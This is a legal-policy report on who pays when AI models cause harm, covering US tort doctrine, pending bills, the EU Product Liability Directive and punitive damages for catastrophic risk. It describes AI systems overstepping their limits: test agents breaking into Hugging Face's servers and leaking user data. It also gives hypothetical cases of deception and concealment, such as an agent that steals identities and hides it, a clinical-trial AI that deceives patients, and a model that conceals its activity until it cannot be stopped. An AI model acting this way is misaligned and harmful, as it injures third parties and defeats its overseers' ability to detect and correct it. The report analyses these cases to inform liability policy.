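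A claim can fail on causation even when the developer was obviously careless. The claimant must show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury, which means a probability above 50 per cent. The safeguard in the example cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, so it would prevent half of the accidents that happen without it. If nothing shows whether a particular accident is one of those, the probability is exactly 50 per cent and the claimant loses. The developer would then pay for none of the accidents. If the safeguard cut the risk to 0.09 per cent, it would prevent 55 per cent of the accidents, and the claimant would win every time. In medical cases, some courts soften this rule by awarding damages for a lost chance of recovery. Detailed records of what an agent did could also show whether a particular safeguard would have stopped it.

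### Products liability and abnormally dangerous activities

Products liability makes a commercial seller legally responsible for injuries that a defective product causes. A claimant can argue that the design was unsafe or the warnings inadequate. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is close to asking whether the company was careless. Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, so a claimant may need less evidence about how the company worked.

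According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if AI models are products, product liability applies only to those sold or otherwise distributed commercially. He concludes that it would not cover models a company uses only internally, stolen models, or many of the models that developers publish for anyone to download.

Strict liability applies to a small group of abnormally dangerous activities, with blasting as the standard example. Under the Third Restatement, the latest edition of an influential summary of American tort law, an activity in common use cannot qualify. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread quickly among developers, which would make it harder to argue that building models with those abilities is uncommon. Courts have also generally refused to extend the rule from people who carry out a dangerous activity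 to those who sell the equipment for it.

He also doubts that courts could decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. One model might attack a power grid on its own, another might find flaws in complicated software, and a third might find flaws only in simple software. These models differ in how much harm they are likely to do, and a court would have to weigh those risks to decide where strict liability begins, as it already must in negligence cases.

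| | Negligence | Products liability | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must show about the developer | It took too little care | It sold a defective product | It carried on an uncommon and highly dangerous activity |
| Does a careful developer pay? | No | For some defects | Yes |
| Does it cover a model the developer never released? | Yes | Probably not | Possibly |
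| Does it cover pure economic loss? | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly because general-purpose models do a lot of good that their developers are not paid for. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of medicine. The answers are worth $50 million a year, of which the developer earns $5 million. They also contribute to $10 million of harm a year, despite every reasonable precaution by the developer. Society gains a net $40 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $5 million a year and would probably make the model refuse such questions. Under negligence, it would owe nothing and could let the model keep answering.

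Weil's proposal that governments subsidise the benefits directly does not fully solve this problem. A general grant would not change the decision, because the developer could take the grant and still make the model refuse. A payment for each useful answer would work, but an official would have to put a value on every kind of answer, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will set up such a scheme.

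He accepts that negligence law needs two changes. Courts should recognise a duty to prevent economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. This would give the defrauded customer a claim.

His second change is a malfunction rule. It would apply when a model's behaviour resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, as when a chatbot actively encourages a child to commit suicide. The claimant could then take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. The jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour, but would not have to. Courts already allow a similar inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto someone in the street. The developer could still show that it had taken reasonable care, and in a stronger version of the rule it would lose unless it proved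 this.

The rule could increase the number of claims as well as the number that succeed. Suppose a company has lost $5 million, a lawsuit would cost it $2 million, and it has a 25 per cent chance of proving carelessness. It can expect to recover only $1.25 million, so it does not sue. If the malfunction rule raised its chance of winning to 60 per cent, it could expect $3 million and would sue or obtain a better settlement. This would raise q, the chance that a victim sues, in the earlier formulas.

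### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil prefers strict liability because he expects courts in negligence cases to ask too little of developers. He helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which is narrower than general strict liability. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Under existing law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims showed that the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the agent's conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

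Some torts depend on a person's state of mind, and many people doubt that an AI model has one. The bill therefore lets a court presume that the model had the state of mind the court would infer if a human had behaved the same way. The developer could try to rebut the presumption.

Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule and Weil's bill would both apply to an agent that steals identities. A developer that had used every known precaution could still win under Ramakrishnan's rule but would have to pay under the bill, which would give it a reason to research better precautions or to delay releasing the agent until they exist. Ramakrishnan's argument about lost benefits is convincing for medical advice, where even a good answer sometimes leads to harm. It is weaker for identity theft, because the theft itself has no benefit worth encouraging. Weil's narrow rule seems the better deterrent for that kind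 of harm, although some developers might respond by limiting what useful agents can do.

Both rules deter less when the harm exceeds what the developer could pay. Ramakrishnan worries that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating risks, and he wants regulation before release in addition to liability.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a lawsuit

Hugging Face, the most obvious claimant, could ask for the cost of cleaning up its systems and the value of its employees' time. But the agents did not physically break anything, and American courts disagree about whether interference with data counts as property damage. If a court treated the loss as purely economic, it might find that OpenAI owed Hugging Face no duty of care.

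Proving carelessness would be easier than usual because OpenAI has published an account of its own lapses. It also estimates that its current monitoring software would have raised the alarm before the break-in, which would help show that the lapses caused the harm. OpenAI could reply that the software has improved since July, or that Hugging Face's own security was poor, which in most states would reduce the damages. In a Californian court, a 2025 state law would bar OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents had acted autonomously.

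Ramakrishnan's wider duty would help Hugging Face more than his malfunction rule. The break-in would have been a crime if a person had done it deliberately, so OpenAI would have owed a duty even if the loss was purely economic. The malfunction rule would add little because there is already good evidence of carelessness. Under a law like the Rhode Island bill, Hugging Face might not need that evidence. No outside customer had directed the agents, so there would be nobody else to blame.

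Products liability is a poor fit because OpenAI had never sold the research model behind most of the attack. It did sell access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Sol agents in the attack ran with reduced safeguards, so they were not the product customers had bought.

A claim for an abnormally dangerous activity would be stronger against OpenAI here than against a company that only sells a model, because OpenAI carried out the activity itself and few companies test large numbers of hacking agents with reduced safeguards. The claim could still fail, because this form of liability is normally limited to physical harm to people and property.

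Hugging Face could also consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which allows some victims to sue. But the law generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) describes a congressional panel in October at which participants warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent because its agent has broken the law.

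Others might have claims from this attack or related incidents, including the Modal customer whose application the agents took over. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI has also admitted that its agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that the software registry RubyGems had to suspend new registrations in May after an attack that independent researchers later linked to OpenAI agents. OpenAI says it is investigating. A registry that loses a few days of new users also has a mainly economic loss.

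Developers can shift some of the risk to their customers by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A term like this does not bind anyone who never agreed to it, so it would not protect a developer from a claim by a victim in Hugging Face's position.

### The suits so far

The best-known lawsuits concern chatbots and suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to fictional characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her case. It allowed her product liability claim to proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes. Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four related ones in Florida,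 Texas, Colorado and New York.

A settlement can compensate a family, but it sets no precedent. The ruling in *Garcia* decided only that the case could continue, not that the chatbot was defective or had caused the boy's death.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in a California state court. That November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT. Other developers are likely to copy this argument about causation and fault. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on a single day that month. In Ramakrishnan's list of cases, only the Character.AI suits have a reported settlement.

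In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, a case from December 2025, the claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. If the claim succeeds, it will show that a developer can owe damages for the death of someone who was not its customer.

Both companies changed their products while the suits were still pending, which fits Weil's view that the expectation of paying affects behaviour. Character Technologies introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. It is unclear how much of the change the lawsuits caused, because the companies were also under pressure from regulators, journalists and California's legislature,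 which in 2025 gave people injured by companion chatbots a right to sue.

These families could also read the conversations on a phone or computer. Victims of a rogue agent may not have such access, because the records of an internal test belong to the developer.

### Evidence from medicine

Most good evidence on whether liability makes people more careful comes from medicine, where states have often changed the rules. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 on pain and suffering damages in malpractice cases. They compared these states with others, using hospital records of adverse events that good care can often prevent. Patient safety gradually worsened in the five states after they adopted the caps. The gradual change suggests that hospitals slowly relaxed their precautions, though other changes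 in those states could also have contributed.

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) studied the American military's health system. Active-duty patients could not sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their family members could, as could anyone treated at a civilian hospital. The study compared these groups and also used the closure of military base hospitals, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. It found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients.

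Liability affected behaviour in both studies, but only the first found that it made patients safer. In the second, the threat of a lawsuit seems to have led doctors to order extra care that did little good. These military doctors also treated family members who could sue, so they may have kept up safe habits with everyone. The effect might have been worse if none of their patients could sue.

AI developers might respond by testing their models more thoroughly, or by producing more paperwork and making chatbots refuse reasonable medical questions, as Ramakrishnan fears. Medicine also differs from frontier AI in how often things go wrong. A hospital treats thousands of patients a year and can see its complication rate rise. The developer in the safeguard example faces a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of disaster, so it could leave out the safeguard for 30 years and still have a 94 per cent chance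 of no accident. Without an accident, it would have no lawsuits to learn from, and evidence from common medical injuries cannot show how it would respond to such a remote threat.

### Bills that would change who can sue

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*, it would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue developers in federal court over an unsafe design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product. The bill would settle whether software is a product, but it may not help someone harmed by a model that its developer never sold.

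A business that uses an AI system could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) says that such a business could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, so a developer could face a future claim over what it does today.

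Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, released in March 2026, would go further. Developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Victims could recover for financial loss and psychological harm as well as physical injury, which would fill much of the gap that Ramakrishnan identified. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", victims would not have to prove that a better one existed. Contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would have no effect. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft by 24 March.

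The Hugging Face attack then moved the debate from chatbots to agents. On 30 September Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI, where he argued that developers should face the same liability as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) describes a push by senators from both parties to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

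The next day Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it did not put reasonable safeguards in place even though it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop the conduct.

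This bill fits the Hugging Face attack better than the AI LEAD Act does. Liability would come from building or running an agent, so it should not matter that OpenAI never sold the research model. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability, and the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Murphy has said that the heads of AI companies could go to prison under the bill, but its criminal provisions could not apply to the July attack because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

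On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, who had worked with Jay Obernolte on the federal safety bills, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties are people or companies harmed by a model they had no part in using, as Hugging Face was in July.

Another group of senators has discussed giving the enforcement role to an official instead. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care, and to send in government auditors. This duty would apply before anyone was hurt. The negotiators were also considering barring states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks.

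Like the FRONTIER Act, these proposals will lapse in January unless Congress passes them. Democrats, who will then control both chambers, are preparing new bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. A bill that only made it easier to sue may have a better chance than one that created a new regulator, because it would be closer to his administration's stated preference for lawsuits.

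## Product liability in the European Union

The AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer, but it gives an injured person no right to damages. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, complains that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. Victims have to rely on other laws, the most useful of which is the revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care.

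The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that a company places on the market or first puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text used 9 December, which left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. A model released earlier stays under the 1985 rules unless its developer later changes it substantially. According to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), both sets of rules are likely to operate for about ten years.

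### Who pays when the product is software

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. A free chatbot is also a product if a company offers it as part of its business. American state courts have not clearly decided whether software is a product.

The directive mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. A model inside another company's product is most likely a component, a term that includes intangible items. Suppose a Dutch firm builds a medical assistant on an American developer's model, and a defect in the model makes the assistant unsafe. An injured patient can claim the full amount from either company, which matters if the Dutch firm is too small to pay. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design or from the Dutch firm's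 instructions. A contract that makes the Dutch firm responsible for the model's errors may shift the final cost to that firm, but it cannot reduce what the patient receives.

A firm that substantially modifies a product becomes a manufacturer itself. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on the firm's own data could be enough.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe. The AI Act already requires foreign model providers to appoint a representative, who could well be liable under this rule.

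Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds a product on such software can still be liable for defects in the software. Frontier developers that publish models for anyone to download might claim the exemption, and courts would then have to decide whether giving away a model to attract customers is a commercial activity.

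### Which losses count

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses.

| Loss | Can the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's belongings | Yes, unless the person uses them only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted private data | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted work data | No |
| Lost money without an injury or damage to property or private data | No |
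| A privacy breach or discrimination | No, though other laws may help |
| A company's own losses | No |

Someone who loses a job after following a chatbot's bad career advice therefore has no claim under the directive. If an AI agent deletes a person's family photographs, the owner can claim the cost of recovering them, unless a free backup exists.

Under the new rules, claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The rules also forbid national caps on liability. The 1985 directive had let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect at €70 million.

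Victims can recover their full material losses, plus compensation for pain and suffering where national law allows it. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss in order to punish and deter. A court therefore cannot raise the award to make up for victims who never claim.

Representative actions can cover more of those victims. Under a separate EU directive, approved bodies such as consumer organisations can sue for many consumers at once, and every member state must have a procedure for this. If a faulty agent destroys €200 worth of private data for each of 10,000 people, few will hire a lawyer, but one organisation could claim €2 million for all of them. A group of businesses could not use the procedure because it protects only consumers.

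### How a claimant proves the defect

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can reasonably expect or that the law requires.

The developer of an AI model holds most of the evidence about it. A claimant who presents a plausible case can therefore ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the developer to compile and explain technical material rather than hand over raw files. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

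At a hearing in the German parliament in April, industry and consumer groups disagreed about this power, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). The chamber of commerce wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and warned of higher prices. The consumer federation wanted victims to have a right to information before they sued. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, saw little need for that right. He argued that a company with a good defence would show its evidence early to discourage a hopeless lawsuit. His argument is weaker when the evidence is damaging and the company hopes that the victim will not risk the cost of suing.

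The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

A wider presumption, which could matter most for AI, applies when proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity. The claimant then needs to show only that the product is likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. Under the recitals, machine learning is an example of complex technology, and the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

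These presumptions could reverse the result in the safeguard example. The missing safeguard would have prevented exactly half of the accidents, so the odds that its absence caused a given accident are even, and an American claimant loses. In the EU, if the court counted the missing safeguard as a defect and presumed that the defect caused the accident, the developer would have to prove otherwise. Even odds would not be enough to prove that either, so the developer would probably pay.

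The development-risk defence suits new technology because a developer owes nothing if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The relevant period includes the time after release while the company still controls the product, for example through updates. Developers usually keep this control over a model that runs on their own servers, so they could lose the defence if researchers discover a danger a year after release. The defence would still protect a developer against liability for an unforeseeable failure, which makes the directive more lenient in this respect than the strict liability Weil wants.

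### How far member states have got

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

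Germany has since joined the countries that are ready. Its parliament passed the law in October, according to SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and the law applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Januschewsky found that Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. On the same day, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland, where several large technology companies have their European headquarters, had not published a draft. The responsible ministry had indicated it would meet the deadline.

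If a member state misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a company. The state's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay.

The national laws will also differ a little. Finland is keeping its long-standing exclusion of the development-risk defence, as the directive permits. Finland and Sweden have also proposed an easier test than "excessive difficulties" for the wider presumption. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this, because it generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules.

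### A claim over a chatbot and a suicide

Suppose a 16-year-old in Germany kills himself in 2027 after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. A small German firm runs the chatbot on an American developer's model, and both products came out after the new rules took effect. His parents sue both companies.

The developer might argue that the harm came from information, which is not a product under the directive. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a newspaper with wrong health advice was not a defective product. The parents could reply that a chatbot differs from a printed page because it generates each answer for one user, and that the defect was its failure to stop or to direct the boy to help. A recital supports them because it keeps manufacturers liable for harm from products they design to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. The greatest uncertainty in the case is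 how courts will distinguish faulty software from harmful information.

To decide whether the chatbot was defective, the court would consider how people, including children, could be expected to use it. A warning on the sign-up page would not make an unsafe product safe. The parents could ask for the conversation records and the companies' safety tests. If the cause was still unclear, the parents could rely on the wider presumption and argue that the chatbot was a likely cause.

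Failures by other people that contributed to the suicide would not reduce the companies' liability to the parents, but fault on the boy's part could. OpenAI has blamed misuse in the American case over Adam Raine's death, but a German court might find that argument weak when a teenager's misuse was foreseeable. The development-risk defence would also be weak, because the American lawsuits have publicised the danger since 2024.

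The parents would have a reasonable chance of winning, but the damages would be small. German courts typically award a close relative about €10,000 for bereavement, plus funeral costs and any lost financial support. Even if each death cost the developer $100,000, a $200 million safeguard would have to prevent 2,000 successful claims a year to pay for itself. Bad publicity from the trial might worry the developer more than the damages.

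### Why a business hit by a cyberattack has no claim

If AI agents being tested broke into a European company in 2027, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could not recover the millions it spent on the clean-up under the directive, because only natural persons can claim compensation. A self-employed victim could not recover anything either if the attack damaged only work equipment and work data.

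The developer has another defence if it has not released the model. It is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and "putting into service" means a first use in the EU in the course of business. A prototype in an American test environment would not meet that definition, so the defence would defeat even a claim by a private person whose own files the agents had destroyed.

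If the agents were a released product and shut down a hospital, an injured patient could claim compensation under the directive, but the hospital could not. The directive exists to protect people, and businesses can more easily insure themselves or negotiate over risk in contracts, although a company that has no dealings with the developer has no chance to negotiate.

The company could still sue under national negligence law, but its prospects depend on the country. French law compensates purely financial losses fairly readily, while German law usually does so only if the defendant meant to cause harm or broke a law designed to protect the victim.

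### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to make these national claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output, provided this was reasonably likely. Both companies and individuals could have relied on these rules.

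Parliament suspended work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission then sent an updated text in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. That September, a study by Parliament's research service recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI, as Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reports. In February 2025, the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal.

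The Commission blames national governments for the withdrawal. According to Soares, Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026 that they had been very reluctant and that nobody expected an agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) also links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

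Parliament was divided. Its internal market committee rejected the proposal in May 2025 by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Axel Voss, the German conservative who handled the proposal in Parliament, argued that one set of rules would be simpler for companies than 27 national ones, as Stieffatre reports in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. His adviser Kai Zenner adds in *Europe struggles to address AI liability* that clear rules would turn an uncertain risk into one that companies could predict and price.

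The summer's break-ins revived the argument. In September, Voss, Benifei and two other members called for an AI Liability Act, and Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI* reports that the gaps they want to close include models still in training and testing. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied in the October debate that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that parts of it had yet to take effect.

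Kokalari's reply does not help a company seeking compensation, because the AI Act provides none. But the withdrawn directive would not have helped much after the Hugging Face break-in either. Many countries restrict claims for purely financial loss, and the proposal would have left those restrictions in place. They are a bigger obstacle than proof, since OpenAI has published its own lapses. To make a difference in such a case, a new act would have to create a right to compensation for purely financial losses and cover unreleased models.

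### What is left for fines

The excluded losses could decide whether the developer in the safeguard example installs its safeguard. Suppose the developer could pay for the whole $500 billion of harm, every victim sued, and the directive were the only basis for their claims. The safeguard would be worth its cost only if the developer were liable for more than $200 billion, or 40 per cent of the harm. If four-fifths of the harm consisted of business losses, the developer would be liable for only $100 billion and would not install the safeguard.

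A fine under Article 101 of the AI Act does not depend on who suffers the loss. Deterring attacks on businesses therefore depends largely on fines, at least in countries where negligence law provides little compensation for financial losses.

A fine could also lead to more damages claims. If the Commission found that a developer had broken its safety duties, an injured person could cite the decision as evidence. A court might treat those duties as mandatory safety requirements and presume a defect, though the directive does not settle whether they qualify. A Commission decision would then deter a developer that expects many private claims more than the fine alone would.

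Fines can make up for the lack of product liability for unreleased models only if the AI Act applies to those models. On the narrow reading of the Act, which excludes them, a developer whose prototype attacks a European business from an American test environment would face neither a product liability claim nor a fine for breaching the Act's safety duties.

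## Harm too large for the company to pay for

If the developer in the safeguard example caused $500 billion of harm, its victims could collect only its $100 billion in assets, leaving $400 billion uncompensated. The safeguard cuts the yearly chance of that harm by 0.1 percentage points, so it prevents $500 million a year in expected harm but saves the developer only $100 million a year in expected liability, half of what the safeguard costs.

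Like Shavell, Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law narrows this gap by excusing careful companies. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. Basic precautions would cost $10 million and cut that chance to 1 per cent. Advanced precautions would cost $50 million and cut it to 0.5 per cent, and comprehensive ones would cost $200 million and cut it to 0.1 per cent. He thinks negligence law gives the developer a significant incentive to go beyond basic precautions.

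His numbers support this for the advanced precautions. With the basic ones, the developer would spend $10 million and pay an average of $50 million in damages. With the advanced ones, it would spend $50 million and owe nothing if a court accepted them as reasonable care. But the developer would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive ones, although society would gain from them, because it would lose only $100 million on average if it took no precautions at all. Other proposals would collect the damages the company could not pay by charging it earlier, or by charging a richer party or the people who run the company.

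### Punitive damages for near misses

After a big enough catastrophe, the company responsible could not pay the damages, and after human extinction nobody could sue. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages to charge developers for such catastrophes before they happen. A model capable of a catastrophe may first cause a smaller accident that the company can pay for, and a court would add the expected cost of the catastrophe to the damages for that accident.

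In Gabriel Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot find enough willing patients, so it deceives or pressures people into joining. Some fall ill and sue. The developers presumably thought the system was safe, but they could not have been sure it would fail in such a limited way. If releasing it carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, they would owe a millionth of the value of the harm from extinction, spread across the patients' cases. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, uses the value American regulators put on a life, about $10 million. At that rate, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion.

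Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each claimant's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the average harm that nobody could ever collect, judged at the time the company trained or released the model.
- CP is the claimant's own loss.
- CT is the average harm from the model that victims could collect.
- EP measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the first also halves the second, EP is 1. If it reduces the second by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
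- EA is the average of that measure over all the injuries victims could collect for.

The first fraction divides the damages among the claimants in proportion to their losses, and the second gives more to those whose injuries have most in common with the catastrophe.

Suppose the invented developer's model could also cause a smaller incident that does $100 million of damage, and that the safeguard cuts its yearly chance from 4 to 2 per cent. Without the safeguard, N is $800 million (0.2 per cent of $400 billion) and CT is $4 million (4 per cent of $100 million). There is only one kind of smaller incident, so the second fraction is 1. A claimant who lost the whole $100 million would receive 25 times N, or $20 billion.

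The safeguard halves both N and CT, so the award stays at $20 billion, but the developer's yearly chance of paying it falls from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. This saves the developer $400 million a year on average, which is exactly the missing incentive. A smaller award would be enough to change its decision. The safeguard already saves it $100 million in ordinary damages, so an award of about $5 billion per incident would cover the rest of the safeguard's cost.

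### If no smaller accident comes first

The smaller accident has to be much more likely than the catastrophe, because the rarer it is, the larger each award must be, and this developer can pay no more than $100 billion. To restore the full incentive within that limit, the safeguard would have to cut the chance of the smaller accident by at least 0.4 percentage points, four times as much as it cuts the chance of the catastrophe.

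A very capable model might hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that his proposal would not work for risks that are unlikely to produce a warning, such as a smaller accident. He told AXRP that these accidents need not happen, as long as companies expect them. But a developer who believes a model will either work well or fail completely will not expect any smaller accidents.

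The Hugging Face break-in shows that smaller accidents happen. It resembles another of Weil's examples, in which a model defrauds people online and perhaps takes over a server before anyone shuts it down. Hugging Face did not sue, partly because of the expense, but the prospect of a multi-billion-dollar award might have persuaded it to.

Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a cheap filter halves the chance of the smaller incident and does nothing else. N stays at $800 million and CT falls to $2 million, so the award doubles to $40 billion and the developer pays the same punitive damages on average. The formula therefore deals with this problem if the court knows what the filter does, but it fails if the filter prevents every smaller incident, because then nobody can sue.

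Courts would also need an estimate of N. Weil suggests that testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research could estimate, for each way a model might cause a catastrophe, whether the model is capable of it and, if so, how likely it is to do it. The total would be a minimum, since the testers might miss some risks. Juries would have to rely on what the company knew or should have known when it released the model.

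Experts disagree about these risks, so two juries could reach very different figures. Weil replies that juries only need to be roughly right on average, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay. He adds that regulators need to know even more, since they must estimate the risk and also decide what companies should do about it.

His first reply is weaker when awards are very large. If nine juries in ten awarded nothing and the tenth awarded $200 billion, the average award would be $20 billion. But the developer could pay only half of the $200 billion, so it would expect to pay $10 billion.

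### What American courts could award

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite such an award if it defended the release of a dangerous model by saying it could not reduce the risk. Weil wants to abolish the requirement but doubts that judges will. Shavell and fellow economist Mitchell Polinsky argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the wrongdoers who escape being sued, but the courts did not adopt their approach. State legislatures could change the rule.

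The Constitution may be a greater obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation. If a court allowed only nine times the compensation, the developer would pay $900 million in punitive damages per incident, and the safeguard would save it only $18 million a year in such damages.

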